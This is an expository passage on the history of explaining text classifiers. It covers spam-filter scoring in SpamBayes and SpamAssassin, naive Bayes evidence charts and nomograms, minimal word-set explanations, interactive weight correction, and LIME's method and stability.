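Here x is the probability to assume for an unknown word, and s is the strength of that assumption, measured in messages. Robinson suggested starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. A word seen once, in spam, then gets (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and a word seen in ten spam messages and no good ones gets 10.5 / 11, or about 0.95, so the number in the explanation now reflects how much data is behind it. Relson and Andree use this formula in *prob.c*, part of the spam filter Bogofilter.

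### Two totals instead of one

Robinson also replaced Graham's way of combining the word probabilities. His method starts from a deliberately false assumption, that a message is a random collection of independent words with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. It tests this assumption with a procedure from the statistician R. A. Fisher, which multiplies the n probabilities together, takes the natural logarithm of the product, and multiplies that by −2. If the assumption were true, the result would follow a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. A very large result means that the message contains too many words with low probabilities to be a random collection.

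That test detects evidence of good mail. To detect evidence of spam, the program runs it again with each p replaced by 1 − p. Let Q(y) be the chance that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom is at least y. In SpamBayes the calculation is

H = 1 − Q(−2 ln[p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ])

S = 1 − Q(−2 ln[(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)])

score = (S − H + 1) / 2

H stands for "ham", the developers' word for good mail, and S for spam. Each is close to 1 when the evidence for that kind of mail is strong. (Robinson's article uses the letters the other way round, with values near 0 for strong evidence.) Hooft (2002), in *chi-squared versus "prob strength"*, suggested the last line to replace S / (S + H), which exaggerated weak evidence. For example, when S is 0.20 and H is 0.05, both weak, the older formula gives 0.80 and Hooft's gives 0.57.

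The method gives S = 0.97 and H = 0.92 for Graham's mixed message, using the same fifteen probabilities. The resulting score is 0.52, compared with 0.90 from Graham's formula. S and H are both high because the message has strong evidence for and against its being spam, and SpamBayes would classify it as "unsure".

The clues no longer add up to the score. If "madam" were the only clue in a message, it would move the score from 0.50 to 0.99, a change of 0.49. Removing it from the mixed message without replacing it lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.46, a change of 0.06. The probability beside "madam" is 0.99 in both cases. A reader can still see whether each clue suggests spam or legitimate mail, and how strongly it does so alone, but can't work out how much it contributed to the score.

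Even programmers found the last step hard to follow. In *Understanding Classifier Code*, Eloff (2004) posted the calculation to the SpamBayes developers' list and asked, almost line by line, what it was for. An error in that step could also go unnoticed. *Mozilla SpamBayes "porting"* describes an attempt to rewrite the filter for another mail program. Given the same 131 clues, the rewritten version scored 0.809 and the original 0.823, probably because of a small error in the chi-square function, which would not have changed the list of clues.

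Robinson reported that, in tests on large collections of mail, the new combination agreed with human judgement more consistently than naive Bayes did. It also represented uncertainty better. For example, someone might forward a spam message to a friend while discussing spam, a kind of message that the filter of 1998 had misclassified. Robinson's method tends to give such a message a score near the middle of the range, while naive Bayes often gives it a spam probability close to 1. But Robinson acknowledged that his result was "not a probability at all", only an indicator. The most successful version of Graham's idea therefore produced a score, although Graham had wanted to replace scores with numbers that had a clear meaning.

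### Reading the clues

SpamBayes let users see this evidence for any message. Its plug-in for Microsoft Outlook had a command called "Show Spam Clues", and other versions could write the clues into a header. SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) told users who disagreed with a classification to look at the clues first, and to include them if they asked the mailing list for help. Meyer (2005), in *Run filter and only return a report*, answered a user who had quoted part of one such report. The filter had given the message a score of 0.999998, with *H* at 0.0000048 and *S* at 1. Seven of its 28 clues were these:

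| Clue | Spam probability | Good messages containing it | Spam messages containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-mailer:microsoft office outlook, build 11.0.6353 | 0.169 | 2 | 7 |
| url:org | 0.255 | 13 | 86 |
| skip:r 10 | 0.284 | 28 | 216 |
| url:www | 0.385 | 63 | 767 |
| virus:src="cid: | 0.720 | 3 | 151 |
| from:addr:level3.net | 0.845 | 0 | 1 |
| subject:\xe4 | 0.845 | 0 | 1 |

Such reports listed Robinson's two totals as `*H*` and `*S*`, with asterisks to distinguish them from ordinary tokens. A score of 0.50 can mean that the clues conflict or that there is hardly any evidence, and someone who wants to correct the filter needs to know which. Both totals are near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second.

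The counts let a reader check the probabilities. A token seen once, in spam, scores 0.845, as Robinson's formula gives with s = 0.45, instead of his 0.75. The first row counts the Outlook version as evidence of good mail, even though it appeared in more spam than good messages, because the formula compares rates. The token was in 0.4 per cent of the spam and 2.2 per cent of the good mail. The report also showed the imbalance in the filter's training, since its owner had used 1,733 spam messages and only 89 good ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. SpamBayes advised against training on more than four times as much of one kind as the other.

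Few of these clues would mean anything to an ordinary user. "Skip:r 10" stands for a long word beginning with "r", which the program recorded only by its first letter and approximate length. The SpamBayes project warned that German, which has many long words, would produce a lot of these tokens, and that languages written without spaces, such as Japanese, would produce little else.

The clues could show that the words were not the problem. In *Whitelist for SpamBayes for Outlook*, True (2003) replied to a user whose filter kept classifying a friend's emails as "unsure", although he had trained it on many of them. In the example he posted, *H* was 99.97 per cent, *S* was 25.07 per cent, and the score was 12.55 per cent. The four strongest clues for good mail came from the friend's name, address and mail server, and each had appeared in 52 or 53 good messages and no spam. Most of the other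 clues came from a link to a news story. One was "eo", a fragment of the web address, which had appeared in 102 spam messages and no good ones.

Peters pointed out that his own copy of SpamBayes would have accepted the message, because he had set it to treat anything scoring below 20 per cent as good mail. True explained that the user had a related program, SpamAtBay, which set that cut-off at 10 per cent. SpamAtBay also came with statistics from some 30,000 messages to get new users started, and these outweighed the user's own training. Raising the cut-off would solve most of the problem without changing any word's probability.

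Developers used similar lists to find shortcuts in their training data. While testing Robinson's method in Bogofilter, Greg Louis investigated an innocuous message that had scored about 0.93. One of the words responsible was "fetchmail-5.9.14", the name and version of a program for collecting mail. Louis had added a lot of spam to his collection since that version came out, so the filter treated the version number as a sign of spam.

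Peters looked for such problems across the whole filter by counting how often each token was among the final clues for a message. When he began to use the recipient line, "bruceg" became one of the two most frequent decisive clues in the database. His spam and good mail came from different sources, and the filter was using "bruceg" to tell them apart. A report on one message could have shown that the token mattered there, but the count showed that good test results depended on it. Peters noted that the count worked less well with Robinson's method, where it mainly picked out common words.

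### What senders can learn

Senders can read the evidence too. ClickZ's *tune up your email program with spamassassin* describes a company newsletter that received 1.5 points under a rule called "Something for Adults" because it reported on a lawsuit by an "adult entertainment trade group". The article suggests rewording the phrase, but the publisher left it alone because the rest of the message was clean. Honest publishers can use such reports to correct false alarms, and spammers can use them to disguise advertisements. Graham mentioned a company that already offered to run clients' mail through SpamAssassin and tell them whether it would pass.

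Rules that subtract points from a message's spam score are especially easy to exploit, since a sender can add whatever triggers them. Skoll (2003), in *Negative scores*, therefore recommended setting almost all of these scores to zero. This prevents the exploit but also removes evidence that protects legitimate mail.

Graham proposed training each filter on its owner's mail. He often received email about the programming language Lisp and had never seen spam that mentioned it, so his filter treated the word "Lisp" as strong evidence that a message was legitimate. Another person's filter would favor different words. A spammer who tested messages on their own copy of the filter would therefore learn little about anyone else's, and would have to send out a trial mailing after every change.

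Graham's own errors show both sides of the argument. One spam message got past his filter because it contained "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", along with "morris", the name of a friend. Most people's filters would have treated those words as neutral. But Graham also had trouble with advertisements for contract programming, whose senders used the vocabulary of his real mail without needing to see his word list. Personal training protects people only if their own mail shapes the statistics, and the SpamAtBay user's filter still relied heavily on the 30,000 messages that every new user received with the program.

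### What users see today

SpamAssassin still produces a list of rules and points, and its word-based component now contributes to it. The component combines words with the chi-square method, as the copy of the code that Apple distributes shows. Apache SpamAssassin's *Why do the message score and the number of stars show something different?* gives an example with these points:

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
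| BAYES_99: the words indicate a spam probability of 99 to 100% | 5.000 |
| MSGID_FROM_MTA_ID: the receiving system added the message's ID | 1.723 |
| HTML_IMAGE_ONLY_16: images with little text | 1.047 |
| FORGED_OUTLOOK_HTML: a format that Outlook cannot send | 0.629 |
| MIME_HTML_ONLY: no plain-text version | 0.177 |
| HTML_MESSAGE: the message contains HTML | 0.001 |
| **Total** | **8.577** |

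More than half the total comes from BAYES_99, and that line names no words. The printed report also rounds each rule's score to one decimal place, so the visible points add up to 8.5 while the stated total is 8.6. The program deliberately makes one exception to the rounding, printing a score of 4.995 as 4.9 because 5.0 would look like spam.

Administrators can make the words visible. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, the configuration manual, describes optional headers that list the strongest tokens for spam and for good mail, five of each unless the administrator chooses another number. In the most detailed format, an entry looks like this:

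0.989-6--0h-4s--4d--remove.php

The token "remove.php" has a spam probability of 0.989. It has appeared in four spam messages, most recently four days ago, and in no good ones. Its "declassification distance," as the manual calls it, is 6, meaning that the filter would no longer consider the token a sign of spam if it had appeared in at least six more good messages. Graham's list shows how strongly each word counts, and this number adds how much more training it would take to change that. It applies only to the token and does not show whether the message would then get through.

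Even the ordinary report can take some effort to find. cPanel's *How to find the descriptions of SpamAssassin rules* gives people who run web-hosting servers a script that searches the mail log for a message's ID and then looks up the description of each rule that matched. According to JAM Software's *Why is e-mail detected as spam*, Outlook users can find the report by right-clicking the message, opening "Message Options" and looking among the Internet headers.

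## Evidence charts, minimal word sets and user corrections, 2003 to 2015

While spam filters listed their evidence as tokens and rules, researchers using other additive classifiers began to show evidence in charts. The charts let readers compare the features' contributions by eye and, in some systems, trace them back to the training data.

### Stacked bars for naive Bayes

*Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications* (Szafron, Greiner and colleagues, 2003) describes charts for Proteome Analyst, a website that predicts what a protein does. The program finds the three most similar proteins in a database and collects tokens such as "magnesium" and "inner membrane" from their entries. A naive Bayes classifier, trained on 2,539 labelled proteins with 1,259 different tokens, then chooses a class.

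The chart has one bar per class, divided into segments for the tokens. Segment lengths are base-2 logarithms, so one extra unit of length doubles the odds. For a protein from the bacterium *E. coli*, the bar for "transport and binding" was about 45 units long and the bar for "cellular processes" about 43. That two-unit difference means odds of 4 to 1, from probabilities of 0.774 and 0.188, even though the bars look nearly equal. Each token's segments also have to be compared across the bars. "Inner membrane" was 8.1 units long in the transport bar and 5.4 in the other, so it favoured transport by 2.7 units, or about 6.5 to 1. Another token favoured cellular processes by 2 to 1.

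The program gives five tokens their own segments and merges the rest into one. By default it picks the five that most favour the predicted class over the others. Users who suspect that another token matters can swap it in. Szafron and colleagues swapped in five of the tokens that were most informative across all proteins. The new chart described the same calculation as the first, and both were correct, but two of its five tokens favoured cellular processes, and most of the tokens that had decided this case were now in the merged segment.

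A segment's length can also mislead readers about how many training examples contained a token. "Magnesium" had a length of 7.2 for energy metabolism and 8.2 for fatty acid metabolism, yet it appeared in 13 training proteins of the first class and only 7 of the second. The token was relatively more common in the second class, which had about 60 proteins against 225 in the first. A more detailed version of the chart splits each segment into one part for the count and another for the class size.

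Users could also list the training proteins that had a given token. "Inner membrane" appeared in 32 transport proteins and 6 proteins from cellular processes. Five of those 6 also had the token "protein transport", compared with one of the 32. Naive Bayes does not model this connection between the two tokens. While checking the explanation for an *E. coli* protein, a colleague of the developers discovered that three yeast proteins in the training data had the wrong labels, which a list of contributions alone could not have shown.

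*Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers* (Poulin, Eisner and colleagues, 2006) extended the approach to other additive models in a framework called ExplainD. It covered logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM). Both compute a weighted sum, but the SVM's weights are set to leave a wide gap between the classes. ExplainD let users try out changes to a case and, where possible, trace the evidence to its source.

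### Nomograms

A nomogram is a chart for doing a calculation without arithmetic. The French mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne invented it in 1891, and doctors use nomograms of logistic regression models to estimate the outcome of cancer treatments. *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, by Možina, Demšar and colleagues, adapted them to naive Bayes in 2004. Its example was the 2,201 passengers and crew of the *Titanic*, of whom 711 survived.

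Each attribute has a horizontal line with its possible values marked along it. The reader finds the value that applies, reads off its points on a scale at the top, adds up the points for all the attributes, and converts the total to a probability on a scale at the bottom. The points are contributions to the log-odds, rescaled so that the largest is 100. The counts that Možina and colleagues give produce these values:

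| Value | Contribution to log-odds of survival | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +1.74 | 100 |
| First class | +1.25 | 72 |
| Child | +0.83 | 48 |
| Second class | +0.39 | 23 |
| Adult | −0.05 | −3 |
| Third class | −0.35 | −20 |
| Crew | −0.42 | −24 |
| Male | −0.57 | −33 |

A child in first class has 120 points, which corresponds to a survival probability of about 80 per cent. The length of a line shows how much its attribute can matter. Sex has the longest line and age the shortest. The chart can also show confidence intervals, such as a 95 per cent interval of 0.87 to 0.92 for a woman in first class. These intervals account for uncertainty from small numbers of people but not for errors in the independence assumption.

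On a nomogram for text, each word would have a line with two marks, one for its presence and one for its absence. The mark for the presence of "free" would be at +1.39, its contribution in the three-word message scored earlier. The mark for its absence would be at −0.41, because 60 of the 100 spam messages and 90 of the 100 legitimate ones lacked it. A filter with thousands of words would need thousands of lines, so a printed chart could show only some of them.

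Zero means different things in different methods. In the naive Bayes nomogram, it means that a feature's value is unknown. In the usual chart for logistic regression, zero is the feature value with the lowest score, so every other value counts in favour of the class. The same model can therefore appear to contain evidence both for and against a class, or only for it, depending on the baseline.

### Why correlated words get different weights

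Možina and colleagues lined up the two kinds of chart to compare the models. The charts looked very alike except for the position of "crew". All the crew were adults and most were men, so naive Bayes counts some of the same evidence twice, once for being crew and once for being male. It gives a man in the crew a survival probability of 14 per cent, although 24 per cent of the crew survived.

The difference arises because naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, while logistic regression fits all its weights together. A word's weight in logistic regression therefore measures how the odds differ between messages that are the same except for whether they contain that word.

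An invented set of 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages shows how far apart the two can be.

| Words in the message | Spam | Legitimate | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither "free" nor "offer" | 39 | 78 | 1 to 2 |
| "offer" only | 1 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| "free" only | 12 | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| both | 48 | 16 | 3 to 1 |

"Offer" appears in 49 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones, so naive Bayes gives it a contribution of ln(49/20), or +0.90. Logistic regression gives it a weight of ln(1/2), or −0.69, because "offer" halves the odds of spam whether or not "free" is present. Neither number is a mistake, because "offer" is a sign of spam if nothing else is known about the message, but a sign of legitimate mail once "free" is taken into account. For a message with both words, logistic regression gives the correct odds of spam, 3 to 1, while naive Bayes gives about 8 to 1.

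When words always appear together, the data don't determine how to divide the weight among them. Programs usually divide it by adding a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is smallest when the words share the total equally. Ten such words would each get a tenth of the weight, and a ranked list might leave out all ten even if together they were the model's best evidence.

A word's weight measures only how much the score changes when someone deletes the word. It does not measure a causal effect of the word on what kind of message it is, because a fraudulent message is still fraudulent without the word. If the developers of the invented filter removed "free" from its vocabulary and retrained it, the weight of "offer" would change from −0.69 to +1.35, even though the messages were the same.

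### The fewest words that change the label

Evidence charts show how much each word contributed, but not which words were enough to decide the label. To identify those words, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) proposed explaining a classification with a minimal set of words from the document. Removing every occurrence of all these words changes the class, but removing only some of them does not. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han later applied the same idea to decisions in general.

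Checking every possible set is out of the question for most documents, since a page with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five. Martens and Provost therefore used a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising set found so far:

1. Remove each word by itself and recalculate the score. If the class changes, record that word as an explanation. Otherwise, keep it as a partial set.
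2. Choose the partial set whose removal moves the score furthest towards the other class.
3. Make new sets by adding each of the document's remaining words to it in turn. Discard any that contain an explanation already found, because they can't be minimal.
4. Test the new sets. Record those that change the class and keep the others as partial sets.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds. Martens and Provost set the limit at 30.

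For the three-word message, the first step is enough to find an explanation. The message scored +2.08, or odds of 8 to 1 that it is spam, and it would be classified as legitimate if its score fell below 0.

| Words removed | New score | Odds of spam | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | +0.69 | 2 to 1 | spam |
| prize | −0.92 | 1 to 2.5 | legitimate |
| meeting | +4.38 | 80 to 1 | spam |
| free, meeting | +3.00 | 20 to 1 | spam |

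With a spam probability cut-off of 0.5, removing "prize" changes the label and removing "free" does not, so "prize" is the only minimal set. With a cut-off of 0.7, removing "free" would also change the label, because the probability would drop from 0.89 to 0.67. "Free" would then be a second minimal set, although its contribution had not changed.

For a linear model, the first set the search finds is always one of the smallest possible. Removing a set of words lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, so among sets of a given size, removing the words with the largest contributions lowers it most. The search adds words in that order. If it finds a set of five words, removing the four with the largest contributions was not enough, so removing any other four would not have been enough either.

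The argument fails for non-linear models, where removing one word can change the effect of another. Martens and Provost tried to shorten the explanations for these models by replacing several words with fewer others. This saved a word in less than 1 per cent of cases and took up to two hours per explanation, so they left it out.

### Adult pages and news stories

Martens and Provost tested the search on a problem from online advertising. Companies do not want their advertisements to appear on pornographic pages, but the owners of wrongly blocked pages lose money and may demand a reason. The data contained 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and 73,730 different words. Martens and Provost trained a linear SVM and a non-linear one, and allowed explanations of up to 30 words.

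| | Linear SVM | Non-linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Pages classified correctly | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Adult classifications explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average time to find the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The non-linear model took longer mainly because each calculation of its score was slow, and the search needs a great many of them.

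A list of the linear model's highest-weighted words would have been a poor substitute for explanations of individual pages. Martens and Provost found that such a list needed more than 2,000 words before it contained a complete explanation for even half the pages. "Porn" was not among the top 700 words, and "xxx" was not among the top 10,000. Different words led the model to classify different pages as adult. The explanation for one Spanish page, for example, consisted almost entirely of Spanish words.

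One typical set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" fits because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Other sets exposed faults in the model. The model no longer classified one harmless page as adult when the program removed "searches" and "airline". The explanation for another included "investments", "index" and "fund". The most similar page in the training data shared 44 of its 57 words and had an adult label. That label might have been wrong, or the adult content might have been in images that the classifier could not read.

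Some of the classifier's apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. One page labelled harmless had a 35-word explanation that included "porn", "nudity", "hardcore" and "explicit". Pages classified as adult but labelled harmless had shorter explanations on average than pages both classified and labelled as adult (9.2 words against 15.3), and the search found explanations for more of them (90 per cent against 76). This helps developers, who mostly want explanations of apparent errors.

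In a second study, Martens and Provost classified about 20,000 newsgroup posts into seven broad categories, with a vocabulary of 26,214 words. Explanations of at most ten words covered roughly 90 to 95 per cent of the positive classifications, and 30 words were enough for all of them. Finding the first explanation took between 0.02 and 0.08 seconds for the linear models. The classifier had put a post about organ donation in the category that contained the atheism group instead of in science. Removing either "atheist" alone or "god" and "believe" together changed the classification. Other explanations contained "unm" and "umd", which look like parts of university addresses. Martens and Provost took these as a sign of possible overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data.

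### What a minimal set leaves out

The explanation "prize" omits "meeting", the only evidence that the three-word message was legitimate. A minimal set for the predicted class normally contains no opposing evidence, because in a linear model, removing such words only strengthens the prediction. To find opposing evidence, Martens and Provost took all 46 adult pages that the linear model had missed and searched for words whose removal would change the classification to "adult". For one page, these were "watch" and "bikini". The words that most often kept these pages from being classified as "adult" were "found", "blog" and "policy".

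A minimal set also does not show how far the new score is past the threshold. On one adult page, removing seven words lowered the score from 0.229 to −0.002, just below the threshold of 0, so the rest of the page still contained nearly enough evidence for the original label.

Most documents have several minimal sets. On average, the search found 25 for each page it explained with the linear SVM, although it stopped once it had at least ten. Many differed by a single word. Someone who sees only one set may think its words were essential when other words would have worked too. According to *Tutorial TextData SEDC*, a later version of the program stops by default after finding one explanation.

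Even the full search can miss some minimal sets. In its first round of expansion on Anna's email about free tickets, it finds the three minimal sets that contain "free". It then uses its remaining rounds to add combinations of the seven zero-weight tokens to "free", because all of those sets have a lower score than any set without "free" that it has tested so far. It reaches the limit of 30 rounds before finding the fourth minimal set, which consists of "claim", "tickets" and the exclamation mark.

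For 16 per cent of the pages classified as adult, the search on the linear model found no set of 30 words or fewer. Some of these pages had too many clues that were weak or strong, so a missing explanation can mean that the evidence was overwhelming. Martens and Provost suggested showing the best partial set in such cases. They did not test whether the explanations improved people's understanding or judgement.

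### Letting users change the weights

Other researchers showed users the classifier's evidence and let them correct it. In the first studies, from 2007 to 2009, corrections to the words could improve a classifier's predictions, but some users made the predictions worse.

In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (2011), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues asked 22 students, working in pairs, to correct a program that sorted email into five folders. The students could ask why a message was going to a particular folder, see a bar for each word, and drag the bar to change the word's weight. This display of the evidence was complete and accurate, but with about 6,000 words it was hard to act on. The pairs ran into an average of 29 difficulties in 40 minutes. Of these, 40 per cent were about which word or message to change, and another 28 per cent were about how a change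 had affected other predictions.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, therefore started with far fewer words. Their program, EluciDebug, used naive Bayes to sort messages about hockey and baseball. It began with only the ten words with the highest information gain, another name for the mutual information that Sahami and colleagues had used to choose features. Kulesza and colleagues wanted to show users every word the classifier used without overwhelming them. In earlier tests, increasing the number of words from 10 to 50 had not made the classifier more accurate.

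Users could add words, remove them, or drag their bars up and down. Dragging a bar changed the number of imaginary occurrences that naive Bayes adds to a word's real count. Suppose a word has occurred four times in hockey messages and the program adds one imaginary occurrence, for a total of five. A user who wants to double the word's importance might raise the imaginary count to six, for a total of ten. If the real count later rises to eight, the program raises the imaginary count to twelve, so that new messages do not weaken the correction.

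The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations that only let them label messages. Both groups began with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

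| | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| F1 gain per action, selected words | 0.34 points | 0.16 points |
| F1 gain per action, all words | 0.97 points | 0.65 points |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the selected words, each action by an EluciDebug user improved the classifier's F1 score about twice as much as an action by a user who could only label messages. But EluciDebug users added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, including most of the original ten, so their classifiers finished with about 36 words, while the other group's always used ten. When Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled did better, because it had labelled almost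 four times as many messages. Correcting words was more effective when users took only a few actions, and labelling became as effective when messages were plentiful and quick to label.

The scores for understanding came from a test in which participants explained how a similar classifier would label 12 short messages. EluciDebug users scored 52 per cent higher than the other group. About three quarters of the difference came from words that had no obvious connection with the topic but happened to occur in the training messages. EluciDebug users scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the other group scored 2.8. However, only the EluciDebug group had a chart of the important words during the test. The result shows that people could use such a chart to predict the classifier's behaviour, but not how much they had learned about the classifier during the half-hour.

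The test also covered the other part of a naive Bayes prediction, the number of messages already in each folder. EluciDebug showed this as a bar graph beneath the words in every explanation. Its users averaged 1.8 out of 8 on those questions, and most got none right.

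## Explaining any classifier by removing words: LIME and Shapley values

Evidence charts need a classifier whose score is a sum, which a neural network's is not. But anyone who can run a neural network can change a text and see how the output changes. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko explained single predictions this way, withholding one feature at a time and measuring how far the prediction moved. For text, the equivalent is leave-one-out deletion, which means removing one word, running the classifier again, and treating the drop in the score as that word's contribution. With an additive classifier, this gives each word's exact contribution. For example, removing "free" from the three-word spam message lowered its score by 1.39, the same figure as in its table of contributions.

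The method is fast because a message with 100 different words needs only 101 runs of the classifier. However, *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, the description of a software package that includes it, warns that the method may miss evidence that a model expresses redundantly. Suppose a filter gives a message a spam probability of 0.95 if it contains "free" or "prize" and 0.05 otherwise. In a message with both words, removing either one leaves the probability at 0.95, so the method gives both a contribution of 0. To detect such evidence, a method has to remove several words at once.

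### How LIME works

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes words in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. For text, it has five steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each.
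2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more similar the copy is to the original.
4. Choose a small number of words, K, whose presence or absence best predicts the recorded probabilities.
5. Fit a linear model to those K words, with heavier copies counting for more, and show its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

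L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the classifier, z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain in the copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. L measures how badly g imitates the classifier on the copies. Ω penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any model with more than K words.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, report that LIME makes 5,000 copies of the text by default. For each copy, it picks a number between 1 and the number of different words in the text, with equal probability, and deletes that many words everywhere they occur. Each copy's weight depends only on the proportion of different words deleted. By their formula, the weight is 0.98 when a tenth are deleted, 0.50 when half are, and 0.02 when nine tenths are. LIME's "local" explanations therefore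 use some texts that are very different from the original.

The *TextExplainer* tutorial for the Python library eli5 applies a version of LIME to a newsgroup message about kidney stones. The classifier compresses each text into 100 numbers, so it has no weights for individual words. It gave the medical category a probability of 0.995. Deleting the words that the explanation highlighted ("recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech") reduced this to 0.376, and Christianity became the most likely category at 0.414. This confirms that the words mattered as a group, but it does not test the weight that the explanation gave each one.

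Those numbers are easy to misread. In another newsgroup example, *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) takes "Posting: 0.15" to mean that removing "Posting" would lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. But 0.43 is the linear model's estimate. Running the classifier once more on the text without "Posting" would give the actual probability, which may be different.

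### Christianity, atheism and mail headers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not fix this, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

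To find out how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages on each subject and compared the classifier with one trained on data from which they had removed many such words by hand.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the usual test. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose between the two classifiers after seeing six posts with six-word explanations from each. They tested each combination of explanation method and post-selection method with 100 people. People were good at identifying the better classifier in every version, including with a simple deletion method instead of LIME, though LIME's explanations worked better.

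The choice of posts also made a large difference. The better procedure, "submodular pick", first scores each word's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients across all the explanations. To avoid showing people the same words repeatedly, such as "Posting", it then adds posts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation has the highest total importance among words not yet covered.

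In the next experiment, workers improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw ten posts with ten-word explanations, and the program retrained a separate classifier for each person without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of those, which produced 250 final classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about those pages. The workers also largely agreed on which words to delete. With submodular pick, an average of 200 words were removed, and at least half of the users had chosen 174 of them.

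These workers had an easy fault to spot, since "Host" is obviously not evidence of atheism. A shortcut that looks relevant to the subject would be much harder to notice. The fault was also easy to spot in an experiment with pictures, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

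"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested faithfulness separately, on logistic regression models and decision trees restricted to at most ten words per text. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the words these models used. The simple deletion method did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing. But each explanation had room for every word the model used, and the test did not cover neural networks.

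### What the coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME would report if it could make an unlimited number of copies. In the simplest case, where every copy has about the same weight and the text is long, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to

(average output over copies that keep the word) − (typical average over copies that keep some other word)

Most of these copies are missing many words, so the coefficient describes the word's average effect in fragments of the text, whereas leave-one-out deletion measures its effect in the complete text.

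LIME gives sensible results for simple models. One test model answered 1 if a review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave those three words large coefficients, with the largest for "food", and nearly zero to the rest. Another test model was linear and used TF-IDF, a common way of counting words that gives more weight to rare ones and rescales each text to a standard length. LIME ranked the words correctly, but each coefficient was about 1.36 times the word's true contribution because deleting some words increases the rescaled values of the others.

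The bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall, can matter more. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose it. The default explanation would not show that the word's sign depended on the bandwidth.

Their theorem also guarantees little at realistic sample sizes. For a text with 30 different words and the default bandwidth, it requires more than 10⁸⁰ copies, ignoring constant factors. But across 100 runs with only 5,000 copies each, the program's coefficients for the simple models closely matched the theory.

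### Different runs, different words

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can select different words. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this, but later tests found that its robustness depends on the text. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts, using a naive Bayes classifier that distinguished electronics posts from cryptography posts with 92 per cent accuracy. For one post, every run selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another, almost none of the selected words were related to either subject. Zhang and colleagues counted this as a further source of uncertainty, but naive Bayes can also rely on unrelated words, and the model's weights would show whether the classifier or LIME was at fault.

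In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the results with those from the default of 5,000, using three neural classifiers on three collections of text. The average similarity was 82 and 84 per cent on two of the collections and 71.5 per cent on film reviews, and the results differed more for longer documents. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reviews modified versions of LIME, many of them intended to make it more stable. The original remains popular because it works with any model and is faster than computing exact Shapley values, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026).

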